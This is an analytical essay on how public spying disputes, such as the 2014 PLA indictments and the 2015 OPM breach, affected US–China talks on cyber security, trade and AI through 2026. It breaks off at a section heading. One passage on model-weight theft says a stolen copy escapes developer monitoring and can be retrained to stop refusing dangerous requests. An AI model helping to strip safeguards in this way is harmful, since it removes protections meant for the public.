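# Effects of publicized espionage disputes on US–China technology dialogues

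## The dialogues, the disputes and how an effect can be recognised

Since 2013 the United States and China have held official talks on cyber security, trade and artificial intelligence (AI) while publicly accusing each other of spying. The accusations have had no uniform effect on the talks. In May 2014 China suspended a joint working group on cyber security after US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking. Other talks continued, and in September 2015, during a dispute over hacking, the two presidents reached an agreement on the issue. The newest talks date from September 2026 and cover the risks and benefits of AI, a technology in which both countries want to lead.

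In this comparison, a dialogue is a recurring official meeting or standing contact between the two governments on a named subject. A publicized espionage dispute is an accusation of spying or theft that becomes public through a leak, official statement, indictment or sanctions and draws a response from the accused state.

### The dialogues

| Dialogue | Subject | Founded | Level of officials | Fate |
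|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Working Group | Cyber security | 2013 | Senior diplomats below ministers | China suspended it in May 2014 |
| High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime | Hacking and online crime | 2015 | Ministers | Gave way to a successor in 2017 |
| Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue | Policing and cyber security | 2017 | Ministers | One round, then lapse |
| Trade-war negotiations | Tariffs, technology transfer | 2018 | Vice-premier, US cabinet members | "Phase One" agreement, January 2020 |
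| Geneva AI talks | AI risks | 2024 | Senior officials below ministers | One round, then lapse |
| Economic and trade consultation mechanism | Tariffs, export controls, later also AI | 2025 | Vice-premier, US Treasury secretary | Eighth round in September 2026 |
| Board of Trade | Selected trade questions | May 2026 | Trade officials | First meeting in November 2026 |
| AI Dialogue | AI risks and benefits | September 2026 | Vice-premier, US Treasury secretary | Next round due on 27 November 2026 |
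| Incident channel | Warnings of serious AI incidents | September 2026 | Not public | Agreed, details open |

Single visits by ministers, which often prepare or restart such bodies, are not in the table, although a spying dispute can upset them too.

The 2026 AI Dialogue overlaps with the trade talks. On 24 September, China's Commerce Ministry announced that the two sides had discussed AI for the first time under their trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Two days later, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported an agreement to establish the AI Dialogue, along with a next round in November and a channel for AI-related incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) uses the White House's name for the same body, the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Vice-Premier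 He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired the September discussion, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網). Officials also prepared the November round through the trade mechanism. Because the AI Dialogue shares its chairs and preparation with the trade talks, a breakdown over tariffs could stop it even without a dispute about AI.

The Board of Trade is a separate body. Trump and Xi agreed on it in May 2026, and it began work in late September. Its farm group first met on 23 and 24 November, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026).

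Bodies of this kind seldom produce large results, and their value lies mostly in regular contact. Analysts in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) said the September summit brought no major breakthrough but set up working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

### How spying becomes public

An intrusion can stay secret for years. When one becomes public, it is usually in one of five ways, and a single operation may be disclosed in several, months or years apart.

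A press leak requires the least response from the accused state. Unnamed officials or an insider give information to journalists, but no government makes the accusation officially, so the accused state can deny or ignore it. Both delegations can meet the next week as if nothing had happened. A company report provides more evidence. A security firm publishes the malware and network addresses that it links to a foreign intelligence service, or an AI developer describes how outsiders misused its systems. Reporters will then ask the accused state's foreign ministry for comment, but the ministry still doesn't have to reply to another government.

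A public attribution is an official statement that a named state or its agents carried out an intrusion. The accusing government stakes its credibility on the claim. The statement may call on the accused state to stop, but it carries no penalty by itself. The accused state almost always responds, usually with a denial and a countercharge, because silence would look like assent.

An indictment turns the accusation into a criminal case against named people. In the United States a grand jury approves the charges and prosecutors then publish them, often with a good deal of evidence. The indictment formally requires the accused to appear in court, but the two countries have no extradition treaty, so an officer serving in China is very unlikely to do so. Beijing sees the indictment as a claim that an American court may judge Chinese officials for acts done on orders. Diplomats also find an indictment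 hard to trade away, because prosecutors and a court control the case. *Indictment of PLA officers*, an entry by the American think tank Council on Foreign Relations, describes the charges of May 2014 as the first that the US Justice Department had brought against state-sponsored hackers, and as the most direct confrontation with Beijing over such hacking up to then.

The US Treasury can impose sanctions without going to court. It can freeze a person's or company's property under American jurisdiction and forbid Americans to deal with them, with immediate effect. Sanctions are easier to bargain over than criminal charges because they are meant to change the target's conduct and the US government can lift them.

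China has used similar methods. In April 2025, police in Harbin publicly named three alleged operatives of the US National Security Agency and offered rewards for help catching them.

One operation can become public several times, for example through a leak, a company report and an indictment, so the date of a dispute is partly the researcher's choice. A dialogue may continue after the leak and the report, then stop at the indictment. In that case, counting from the leak would make the accusation look harmless for months, while a count that starts only at the indictment would leave out the months when both sides already knew about it.

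### Commercial espionage and spying for national security

American officials accept that states spy on each other's governments and armed forces, and their own agencies do so on a large scale. But they condemn commercial espionage, in which a state backs the theft of secrets to benefit companies, such as a competitor's designs, prices or negotiating plans. The 2014 indictment rested on this distinction. The army unit in the case had entered the networks of American companies, including Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and Alcoa, to get trade information that could help Chinese state-owned enterprises. The Council on Foreign Relations described the charges as part of a wider American effort to establish an international norm against cyber espionage for commercial gain.

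Beijing has several reasons to reject the line. Its official position is that China opposes all hacking and is itself a victim of it, which leaves no permitted kind of spying to discuss. Chinese doctrine also treats economic strength as part of national security, and the state owns many of the country's largest companies, so the border between a company's interest and the nation's is less clear than in American law. Beijing also suspects that the line favors the United States, which drew it. Documents from the former US intelligence contractor Edward Snowden showed that American agencies had penetrated the networks of the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. American officials answered that they do not pass such material to US companies to help them compete, which is a real difference but one that a foreign government cannot verify.

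Xi nevertheless accepted a pledge against commercial theft in September 2015, so Beijing's rejection has not been absolute. The disagreement still affects what each side thinks a dialogue is for. American negotiators come to discuss compliance with a rule, while their Chinese counterparts may see a double standard and want to discuss American spying.

The distinction is hard to apply to advanced AI because the same model can be a company's main product and a tool for cyber operations. If Chinese agents stole a model and gave it to a Chinese AI company, Washington would call that commercial espionage. If they gave it to the army, it would look more like ordinary intelligence work. The victim might not know for a long time which had happened.

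### Copying a model and querying it

Model weights are the numerical parameters, often many billions of them, that software adjusts during training until an AI model gives good answers. They contain most of what training produced and are stored as a computer file. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The developer cannot recall a copy, and anyone who has one and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's monitoring or usage limits. They can also train it further, for instance to stop it refusing dangerous requests.

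Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A company sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers, and adjusts its own model's weights to make similar answers more likely. The second model takes on some of the first one's abilities, mainly in the areas the questions covered. Distillation doesn't give the company the first model's weights, and the company still needs a model of its own to start from. Developers routinely use the technique to make cheaper versions of their own large models.

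Copying a model's weights normally takes a break-in or an insider, and whoever succeeds has the whole model. Querying a model uses a service that the developer offers to customers, so any wrongdoing consists of breaking the terms of use, for example by using false accounts or connecting from a country the developer does not serve. The developer can also monitor and block queries, a defence it no longer has once someone has taken a copy of the weights.

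Headlines may call both "theft", but the distinction matters in diplomacy because it determines what the accused state can reply. Against a charge of distillation, Beijing can answer that private companies paid for answers and learned from them, and that any complaint is a contract dispute. It could not give that answer if there were proof that a state service had copied the weights. The new incident channel has a similar problem of definition. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the channel's text would define an "incident" at all, and gave a stolen model as his first example.

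### What can happen to a dialogue

Suspension is the easiest outcome to recognise because one side announces a halt, usually with a reason. Postponement is milder, since a planned meeting does not take place on its date but both governments still treat the dialogue as ongoing. If the meeting is never held, the postponement becomes a lapse, in which a dialogue stops meeting without anyone announcing its end. A lapse can be recognised only in hindsight, so linking it to a particular accusation is always a matter of judgement.

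Continuation means that meetings go ahead at the planned time and level. A body with no meeting planned therefore cannot be counted as having withstood a shock.

A dialogue may also go ahead with a changed agenda, because one side adds the spying complaint or withdraws a subject it no longer wants to share. An outsider can notice this only by knowing the earlier agenda, and some record of it exists for the AI Dialogue. According to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* from 华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news site, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected the November round to cover the grading of AI risks and rules for reporting incidents, including deadlines. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent instead spoke of sharing methods for testing models and of a direct alert channel. Testing methods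 would be an obvious subject for Washington to withdraw after a theft, since they show how its companies examine their best models.

New agreements are hard to count because leaders announce more than their officials write down. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump told reporters that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when talks on them would start. Bessent described an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included it. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi saying, in general terms, that AI must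 always remain under human control.

Early verdicts can also understate what a summit produced. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* on 25 September that the Washington summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Within a day, both governments had announced the dialogue and the channel. The safest practice is to count only what both governments have put in writing and treat the rest as claims.

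### Telling an effect from a coincidence

There are only about eight main disputes in thirteen years, under three American presidents, and almost every one concerns a different dialogue. That is too few cases to give a reliable rate of suspension, so each has to be assessed on its own evidence.

Espionage disputes also overlap with other quarrels. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, new American restrictions on AI chips were three days old and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia had just resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* also mentioned a trade truce due to expire on 10 January and Republican losses in the midterm elections. If either side had cancelled the next round of AI talks that week, outsiders could not have confidently said which of these was the cause.

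When a dialogue survives a dispute, that needs an explanation just as much. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more room to approve AI talks. That reason would apply with or without a spying dispute. The subject of the dialogue also matters, since farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chip controls, as the consultant George Chen pointed out in The Straits Times. If the Board of Trade keeps meeting during a scandal, that is weak evidence that an AI dialogue would too.

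Timing is the hardest problem in recognising an effect, because governments choose when to publicise an accusation. An administration that wants a summit can delay an indictment until after it, and the charge then appears to do no damage. One that wants leverage may publish just before a meeting. Some accusations are never made public because officials judged a dialogue too valuable to risk. The public record therefore probably over-represents disputes that officials expected the relationship to survive, and it may understate the harm that an unplanned disclosure would do.

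The cases are easier to compare when each account covers what was happening in the dialogue before the accusation, what changed within weeks of it, and what else could explain the change.

Often an accusation had little to disrupt, because some bodies had met only once or had already missed a scheduled meeting. The window for identifying an effect is deliberately limited to weeks. It will miss slow damage, such as officials sharing less at each meeting, but over a year or more too many other things happen, including changes of president, after which American administrations have often dropped or renamed their predecessors' formats. A government's stated reason is useful but not conclusive evidence, because a spying charge can be a pretext for leaving talks that the government already wanted to leave. The evidence is strongest where a dialogue had been meeting on schedule, one side halted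 it within days of the accusation and named the accusation as its reason, and no new tariff or arms sale to Taiwan came in the same weeks.

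## The 2014 indictments and the suspension of the Cyber Working Group

The suspension of the Cyber Working Group comes close to meeting that standard. The group had met on the agreed schedule, and Beijing suspended it on the day of the accusation, in the statement it issued to protest the charges. It is harder to judge how much Beijing gave up, because the group was only thirteen months old and had met twice.

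### From a company report to a working group

On 19 February 2013 the American security firm Mandiant published a report tracing a hacking group it called APT1 to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The firm documented thefts from 141 victims since 2006 and released more than 3,000 technical details, such as domain names, that other companies could use to find the group in their own networks. According to Mcwhorter (2013), in *Mandiant Exposes APT1*, the firm went public despite the risk of losing much of its ability to watch the group because, without a solid link to China, observers could keep dismissing the intrusions as ordinary crime.

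China denied responsibility. Less than two months later, on 13 April 2013, Secretary of State John Kerry announced in China that the two countries would set up a working group on cyber security. The mood was poor. In March President Obama had signed a law restricting government purchases of computer equipment from firms with ties to the Chinese state, and Beijing called the law biased. More than a quarter of the members of the American Chamber of Commerce in China had reported data theft, according to AFP's *China, US to set up cybersecurity working group* (2013).

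Washington had asked for the talks, and US officials regarded the Cyber Working Group as a diplomatic coup, as Pennington reported in *US seeks resumption of cyber talks with China* (2014). Robert Hormats, an under secretary of state, said in Reuters' *US, China agree to work together on cyber security* (2013) that dialogue had to be a means of ending the practices Washington complained of.

American pressure continued through the spring. In May a Defense Department report accused the Chinese government and military of cyber attacks for the first time, and on 1 June Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel publicly rebuked China at a conference in Singapore. Around the same time a US official confirmed that the group would hold its first talks in July. Brookings' *Moving Past Snowden* says the pressure apparently laid the ground for some progress. Up to this point, public accusations had not damaged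 the dialogue and may have helped create it.

### The Snowden disclosures

In early June, shortly before Obama and Xi met in California, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). According to the BBC's *US-China cyber security working group meets*, Snowden told a Hong Kong newspaper that the NSA had led more than 61,000 hacking operations worldwide, many of them against targets in Hong Kong and mainland China.

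Edward Snowden's disclosures changed the two governments' arguments more than the schedule of their talks. Beijing had offered few details when it complained of American hacking, but now it could cite an American insider. It could also answer any complaint about Unit 61398 by asking about Tsinghua University in Beijing, one of the NSA's alleged targets. According to a July 2013 commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, the revelations were likely to help Beijing deflect American charges, and progress on theft would be extremely slow if it came at all.

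The first meeting went ahead in Washington on 8 July. Christopher Painter, the State Department's coordinator for cyber issues, led the American side, and Dai Bing of the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese. Washington Free Beacon's *U.S., China Talk Cyber Theft at Strategic Dialogue* (2013) reports that Eric Rosenbach of the Defense Department also attended. The group included military officials because it was part of the Strategic Security Dialogue, in which diplomats and officers from both countries discuss security. That dialogue met alongside the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, a yearly meeting of ministers.

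### What the group produced

The delegations agreed in July to discuss international rules for cyberspace and to strengthen contact between the two countries' computer emergency response teams, which help organisations deal with attacks. They also agreed to meet again before the end of the year, according to USITO's *US-China S&ED, CWG and SSD Key Outcomes* (2013). The American side raised cyber theft, but the two governments announced no commitment on it. The Chinese account in Capital FM's *China, US discuss cyber security* referred to improving the group "on the basis of mutual respect and equality", which suggests Beijing did not want to be treated as the accused.

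One real advance on rules that summer came outside the working group. In June, a month before the group first met, China accepted in a United Nations expert group that existing international law applies in cyberspace, a position it had previously opposed. Arms Control Association's *U.S., China Meet on Cybersecurity* (2013) also quoted James Lewis, a former US official, telling a congressional hearing that in private the Chinese were no longer disavowing cyber theft. If he was right, private talks could make progress that public statements could not, but he did not say that the admission came in the working group.

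The second meeting took place on schedule in the first week of December 2013. In *Chinese Predictions for Cyberspace in 2014*, Segal found no public report of what the delegations discussed or whether they made progress. He added that such dialogues aim mainly to reduce mistrust, so a lack of announcements does not prove that the meeting failed.

By May 2014, the working group had met twice, and the two governments had a plan for closer emergency contact. Officials had also begun to cooperate on policing some kinds of online crime, including money laundering, child pornography and drug trafficking. A third meeting was due in July.

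### The charges of 19 May 2014

A grand jury in western Pennsylvania charged five officers of Unit 61398: Wang Dong, Sun Kailiang, Wen Xinyu, Huang Zhenyu and Gu Chunhui. Each faced 31 counts covering hacking, sending malicious code, identity theft, economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the U.S. Department of Justice (2014), the officers committed these crimes from 2006 to 2014 against six victims, each of which was doing business or in a dispute with Chinese companies.

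| Victim | Dealings with China | Alleged intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse | Building four nuclear plants in China and negotiating with a state-owned company | Theft of designs for pipes and supports, and of senior managers' e-mails |
| SolarWorld's US subsidiaries | A trade case over cheap Chinese solar products | Theft of files on costs and production, and of lawyers' advice on the case |
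| U.S. Steel | Trade cases against Chinese steel companies | Deceptive e-mails that installed malware, then theft of a list of its computers |
| Allegheny Technologies | A joint venture and a trade dispute with a state-owned company | Theft of login details for almost every employee |
| United Steelworkers union | Public disputes over Chinese trade practices | Theft of senior staff's e-mails about strategy |
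| Alcoa | A partnership with a state-owned company | Theft of thousands of e-mails, some about the deal |

Prosecutors said that Unit 61398 had assigned Huang to do programming for a state-owned company, including a "secret" database for intelligence about the iron and steel industries. Of their allegations, this one most strongly supported a commercial motive. None of the five defendants has stood trial, so no court has tested the allegations.

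The indictment was deliberately limited to economic targets, although Mandiant had reported that the same unit also collected Western national security data. Jon Lindsay, writing in a debate on the website ChinaFile that week, interpreted this as an attempt to reinforce the American norm against commercial espionage. He pointed out that Obama had recently forbidden US agencies to collect foreign trade secrets for the benefit of American companies.

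The Justice Department had several reasons to prefer a public criminal case to another private complaint. China had answered earlier accusations by asking for "hard evidence" that would stand up in court. John Carlin, then head of the department's National Security Division, replied at a Washington event that prosecutors had it and that the indictment described specific acts on specific days. Brookings' *Unit 61398 Indictment Exposes Real Faces and Names Behind Shanghai Keyboards* also records his argument that publicity could deter others even if the five defendants were never arrested. The department printed their photographs on "wanted" posters. According to *Attribution by Indictment*, an article by a professor of international law, the announcement had at least three audiences, the first being Chinese authorities and potential hackers.

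American companies were another likely audience. Graham Webster, also in the ChinaFile debate, cited former Justice Department official Jack Goldsmith's view that the government wanted to show it was fed up with corporate cyber theft. Webster added that the case let the Obama administration show determination while the press kept publishing the Snowden papers.

Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese law, suggested that a victim could instead have sued the Chinese companies that used the stolen information, perhaps in Hong Kong or Singapore. A judgment might have exposed the companies' foreign assets to seizure, and the US government could have kept the working group going because it would not have been the accuser. Creemers conceded that proof would be very difficult and that the first company to sue might lose its access to the Chinese market, which may be why no victim came forward.

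### China's reply

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Qin Gang said the same day that the charges rested on "deliberately fabricated facts" and that the Chinese government and military had never taken part in stealing trade secrets. China had already protested and demanded that Washington withdraw the indictment. Qin also accused the United States of large-scale hacking and wiretapping against Chinese government departments, companies and universities, citing "publicly disclosed information", a clear allusion to Snowden.

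The Chinese Foreign Ministry suspended the Cyber Working Group's activities, citing the American "lack of sincerity" about solving cyber issues through dialogue and cooperation, and warned that further reactions might follow, according to its statement *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014). The ministry did not abolish the group, which left room for a return. An assistant foreign minister also summoned the US ambassador, Max Baucus, to repeat the demand, according to DW's *China summons US ambassador* (2014).

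In *A Setback in China-US Cyber Cooperation* (2014), Li Zheng, a researcher at a state-linked institute in Beijing, explained the phrase "lack of sincerity." He wrote that in China a court is the last place to settle a dispute, so going there signals to the other side that no compromise is possible. He asked whether Washington had set up the group in good faith or had meant the charges as a bargaining chip. Li also noted that American courts are independent, so Beijing did not expect any move to cancel the case. If officials shared his view, they demanded the withdrawal of the charges knowing that it was unlikely.

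The military status of the accused made matters worse. A few weeks later, a counsellor at the Chinese embassy told the lawyer Paul Rosenzweig that serving officers ought to be immune. He also said that China would act against intruders if the United States provided details, but that the United States had never done so. Rosenzweig (2014) replied in *Greetings from the Chinese Embassy* that American officials said they had provided details, to no avail. A year after the Cyber Working Group was created, the two sides still disagreed about whether the United States had given China any evidence.

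### Pressure on American technology firms

Beijing promised to investigate all American suppliers of important information technology, and state media accused companies such as Google, Apple, Cisco and Microsoft of spying. According to Silicon UK's *US China Cyber Initiative Withers After Hacking Charges*, the central government's purchasing office excluded Microsoft's Windows 8 from an order of energy-efficient computers to "ensure computer security". Chinese banks and businesses were also replacing Western computers and software with local products.

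These measures are weaker evidence of retaliation than the suspension. China did not present the investigations as a response to the charges, and the Snowden documents, including those on Huawei reported in March 2014, had already given it a motive for them. In *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2014*, Segal saw a notable increase in pressure on American firms that year but called it partly a by-product of the NSA revelations. The indictment may have sped up a policy Beijing would have pursued anyway.

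Some technology executives complained privately that the Justice Department had not warned them. A US security official confirmed that only a small group had known of the charges in advance.

### The attempts to restart the group

Police cooperation against online crime also stopped. According to iTnews' *China freezes out US in joint cyber crime efforts*, the same official told reporters on 26 June that "we are in time out" and that the Chinese "don't want to talk to us."

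Also on 26 June, Assistant Secretary of State Daniel Russel said Washington would ask for the group to resume at the Strategic and Economic Dialogue in Beijing on 9 and 10 July. He called its discussions "useful and important", according to PBS NewsHour's *U.S. seeks resumption of cyber talks with China* (2014). A senior White House adviser was optimistic that China would return. But FCW's *No thawing of cyber tensions on Kerry's Beijing trip* (2014) reported that the American delegation came home without an agreement to resume the group. State Councillor Yang Jiechi, China's senior diplomat, said the United States would first have to "create conditions" for dialogue.

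During the same visit, the New York Times reported a new allegation that Chinese hackers had tried to access US government personnel files. According to *U.S., China talk cyberhacking amid new allegations* (Klapper, 2014), Kerry heard of it only after the sessions had ended, so the allegation cannot explain the Chinese refusal.

Yang repeated the refusal in October, telling Kerry in Boston that "mistaken U.S. practices" made it difficult to resume cooperation (NDTV, *China Says It's Hard to Resume Cyber Security Talks With US*). By June 2015 Beijing had made clear that it would restart the group only if Washington dropped the charges, which Washington would not do. In the meantime, officials discussed cyber issues on the sidelines of other meetings. Segal (2015) suggested in *Was There Progress on Cyber at the U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue?* that they could expand these conversations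 without formally reviving the group, which would spare both governments a public concession.

The Cyber Working Group never met again. Apart from quiet contacts, the two governments held no official talks on cyber security from May 2014 until December 2015, according to The Diplomat's *China-US Talks on Cybercrime* (2016). The talks resumed in a new body, the High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime, while the charges against the five officers still stood. Beijing had therefore held to its condition for the old group but did not apply it to all talks on cyber security.

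### The dialogues that went on

Beijing kept its retaliation narrow. Three days after the indictment, the Foreign Ministry hosted the annual Consular Dialogue in Beijing as planned. On 8 July the Strategic Security Dialogue, the suspended group's parent body, held its fourth round, attended by a deputy chief of the PLA's General Staff. The next day ministers opened the annual Strategic and Economic Dialogue. The U.S. State Department's *U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue Outcomes of the Strategic Track* (2014) lists a counterterrorism meeting for 15 July, another round of law enforcement talks in the autumn and a new working group on weapons proliferation.

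Military contacts had seemed most likely to suffer, since the accused were soldiers. Robert Daly, an American specialist on China, warned in the ChinaFile debate that naming them could damage a relationship that had recently improved. He cited a visit to Washington by China's top general the week before and China's coming debut in RIMPAC, the large naval exercise the United States hosts in the Pacific. The Chinese navy took part as planned. In October, within days of refusing to resume the cyber talks, Yang visited the Pentagon and talked with Hagel about how to keep up the "positive momentum" in military ties, according to U.S. Pacific Command's *Hagel, Chinese Official Discuss Increasing Cooperation* (2014).

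China probably suspended the cyber group rather than military exchanges partly because the United States wanted the cyber talks more than China did. The World Economic Forum's *Getting to Yes with China in cyberspace* (2017) pointed out that hacking mattered greatly to how Washington saw China, while American conduct in cyberspace mattered much less to how Beijing saw the United States. Suspending the group therefore let Beijing respond to the hacking accusation in the same policy area and withdraw something Washington valued, while giving up little itself. Canceling military exchanges would have meant giving up more.

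### A working channel or an empty one

Chinese commentators argued that the indictment had destroyed a channel that was beginning to work. Li wrote that the group had added momentum to cooperation and eased the tension over both Mandiant and Snowden. Chen Weihua, a Chinese journalist who took part in the ChinaFile debate, blamed Washington for damaging a mechanism that both governments had worked hard to set up. These writers had reason to favor that conclusion, but Russel's description of the talks supports it to some degree, as do the repeated American requests to resume them, which suggest that Washington considered the talks useful.

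Webster, by contrast, thought that suspending the unproductive talks did no great harm. He assumed that the White House was dissatisfied with the group's progress, since otherwise it would hardly have risked the charges. He also thought that two governments with such different interests could not settle rules for cyberspace by meeting every few months. On this view, the Snowden affair had already removed any chance that Beijing would discuss theft seriously.

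The dates count against the stronger version of that argument. Both meetings took place on schedule after the Snowden disclosures. If the NSA's activities had been reason enough for Beijing to leave, the Huawei reports of March 2014 would have been a good occasion, but Beijing stayed. Chinese officials may already have wanted to end the talks and used the indictment as an excuse, but no missed meeting or public complaint about the group before 19 May points to that. Territorial disputes in the South and East China Seas were also straining relations in those months, but they would not explain why cyber talks stopped while other security talks continued.

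The disclosures weakened the group in the area Washington cared about most. Its American founders wanted China to stop stealing commercial secrets, and nothing in the public record suggests that two meetings brought this closer. The indictment ended more modest work on emergency contacts, rules of conduct and ordinary online crime. Segal thought the loss hurt both countries because they shared an interest in preventing third-party attacks on power grids and similar systems, and he believed only a dedicated bilateral channel could make real progress on this.

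The earlier history of Unit 61398 makes it easier to isolate the indictment's effect. Mandiant had accused the unit of much the same conduct in February 2013, and China agreed to a new dialogue within two months. The indictment added names, photographs and the authority of the US government, and China halted that dialogue within hours. Washington's beliefs about the unit had changed far less than the form of its accusation. The comparison is imperfect, since by 2014 the Snowden papers had made it easier for Beijing to take offence.

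### The case for the indictment

Those who defended the charges did not deny that Washington would lose the working group as a result, but they argued that the pressure was more valuable. Tai Ming Cheung, a specialist on the Chinese military, thought in May 2014 that Washington was accepting short-term damage to bring Beijing to serious talks. Cheung also suggested that the indictment might encourage Xi, who had taken charge of cyber policy in February, to bring the army's hackers under firmer civilian control. Webster was sceptical but saw some use in making Beijing wonder what would come next. Evan Medeiros, Obama's adviser on Asia, publicly raised the possibility of punishing the state-owned companies that had benefited from the thefts.

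Early evidence did not support the indictment's defenders. Five weeks after the indictment, the official who spoke of a "time out" said that Chinese attempts to enter American networks had not declined at all. In October the FBI warned companies of further attacks by hackers it believed had Chinese government backing.

Better evidence for their argument emerged at the end of 2015. Current and former US officials told the Washington Post that the PLA had scaled back its theft of commercial secrets after the charges and had not substantially resumed it, according to Roll Call's *Chinese Military Reduced American Hacks American After Indictments* (2015). One official described "a very significant decrease". *Detect, Disrupt, Deter* (2016), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the case perhaps the most effective act of cyber deterrence the United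 States had ever taken.

This evidence is limited because it comes from unnamed officials of the government that brought the charges and concerns only the army. Infosecurity Magazine's *China's Military Has Reduced Cyber Espionage Attacks* (2015) added that a civilian agency may have taken over much of the work. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) noted that researchers still disagree about whether such charges deter.

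The defenders' argument about the dialogue depends on whether the pressure of 2014 helped produce Xi's September 2015 pledge against commercial theft. This is possible, since the pledge came after the indictments, but sixteen months separated them, and by then a far larger breach, of the US government's personnel records, had come to light.

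## The 2015 personnel-records breach and the Obama–Xi cyber agreement

In the summer of 2015, the US and Chinese governments were holding no official talks on cyber security, and American officials privately blamed China for the theft of US personnel records, one of the most damaging cyber thefts in US government history. By the end of September, Obama and Xi had agreed on a rule against commercial cyber theft and on a new cybercrime dialogue led by ministers. The breach added to American pressure on Beijing, but the rule did not cover that kind of spying.

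### The theft of the personnel records

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps records on US government employees, and in 2015 it also held their background-check files. On 4 June 2015 it disclosed that intruders had taken data on about 4.2 million current and former employees. In late May, while strengthening its systems after that breach, it had found a second theft, this time of background-check data, which it announced on 9 July had affected 21.5 million people. According to the agency's statement in HSDL's *OPM Data Breach*, 19.7 million of them had applied for a background check, and most of the other 1.8 million were applicants' spouses or partners.

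Published totals differ because many people were in both sets of records. eWeek's *OPM Admits Breach Had Wider Reach* added the two figures to get 25.7 million. About 3.6 million people were victims of both thefts, according to Defense One's *Second OPM Hack Stole Data of 21.5M People, Including Biometric* (2015), so the actual total is about 22.1 million.

The background files contained health, criminal and financial histories, and the names of relatives and friends whom applicants had given as references. OPM's July estimate also included 1.1 million sets of fingerprints. A foreign intelligence service could search such files for officials with debts or secrets and try to recruit them, and the US government began taking measures to counter this. OPM had an earlier warning in 2014, when it investigated an intrusion that dated back to March of that year and that the authorities traced to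 China (Krebs on Security, 2015).

### Why Washington did not accuse China

OPM announced the breach but did not name a culprit. US officials speaking anonymously accused China, as did the security firm CrowdStrike, which used forensic information from the government.

The White House decided not to blame China publicly, according to *US avoids blaming China in data theft seen as fair game*, a Washington Post report republished by SBS. Officials worried about revealing how they knew. Their evidence probably included intercepted communications of foreign officials, and one official said the benefit of naming China would not outweigh the loss to intelligence collection.

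US officials regarded the theft of the personnel records as ordinary espionage. Director of National Intelligence James Clapper was among those who expressed grudging admiration for it and said American agencies would do the same. Michael Hayden, a former head of the NSA, said he would have taken such records "in a heartbeat" if he could. Criminal charges like those of 2014 were unlikely because China might respond by charging NSA employees.

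Timing may have played a part too. When OPM announced the full scale of the theft on 9 July, China was taking part in the final negotiations over Iran's nuclear program. Two people who had discussed the breach with US officials mentioned this complication to The Daily Beast (*Team Obama Knows China Is Behind the OPM Hack*).

Robert Knake, a former White House cyber official, criticised the restraint. He pointed out that governments arrested or expelled spies during the Cold War, whereas hackers could now steal far more without personal risk. The policy also suggested that Washington would do more to protect company secrets than its own employees. One senior official described a middle course in which the government would impose sanctions without mentioning the breach, then tell Beijing privately that the breach was part of the reason.

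Because Washington did not formally accuse China, Beijing had no charge to reject and no named officers to defend. It also had no cyber dialogue left to suspend. The annual Strategic and Economic Dialogue met in Washington in late June, less than three weeks after OPM's first announcement.

### The sanctions order and the August leak

Obama had gained a new sanctions power two months before the breach became public. *Executive Order 13694* (White House, 2015), signed on 1 April, allows the Treasury secretary, after consulting the attorney general and the secretary of state, to freeze property under American jurisdiction. It applies to people responsible for cyber activity from abroad that significantly threatens US national security, foreign policy or the economy. The activity must involve serious harm to critical infrastructure, major disruption of computers or networks, or large thefts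 of money, trade secrets or personal data. Thefts count only if they are for commercial advantage or private financial gain, a condition that fits the theft of factory designs better than the theft of personnel files.

The order also applied to a foreign company that did no hacking itself but received or used trade secrets it knew had been stolen through a computer network. Prosecutors had charged no such companies in 2014. The Treasury could now, without warning, forbid Americans to deal with one. For a large state-owned company with business abroad, that was a much greater danger than an indictment of army officers.

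On 30 August the Washington Post reported that the administration was preparing "unprecedented" sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals that had benefited from stolen trade secrets. A final decision might come within two weeks, according to The Stream's *U.S. Developing Sanctions against China over Cyberthefts*, which carried the report. The planned sanctions did not address the OPM breach because officials classed it as traditional intelligence work, according to CIO's *U.S. readies sanctions against China for cyber-spying* (2015).

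Xi was due in Washington in less than four weeks. In *Xi's First State Visit to US*, Glaser and Vitello (2016) concluded that the leak was timed to force action before he arrived. In *More Harmful Public Hand-Wringing on Possible Sanctions Against China for Cyber Theft*, Goldsmith (2015) objected to debating the penalties in public. Within two weeks, however, a senior Chinese envoy was in Washington negotiating about them.

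### Meng Jianzhu's visit

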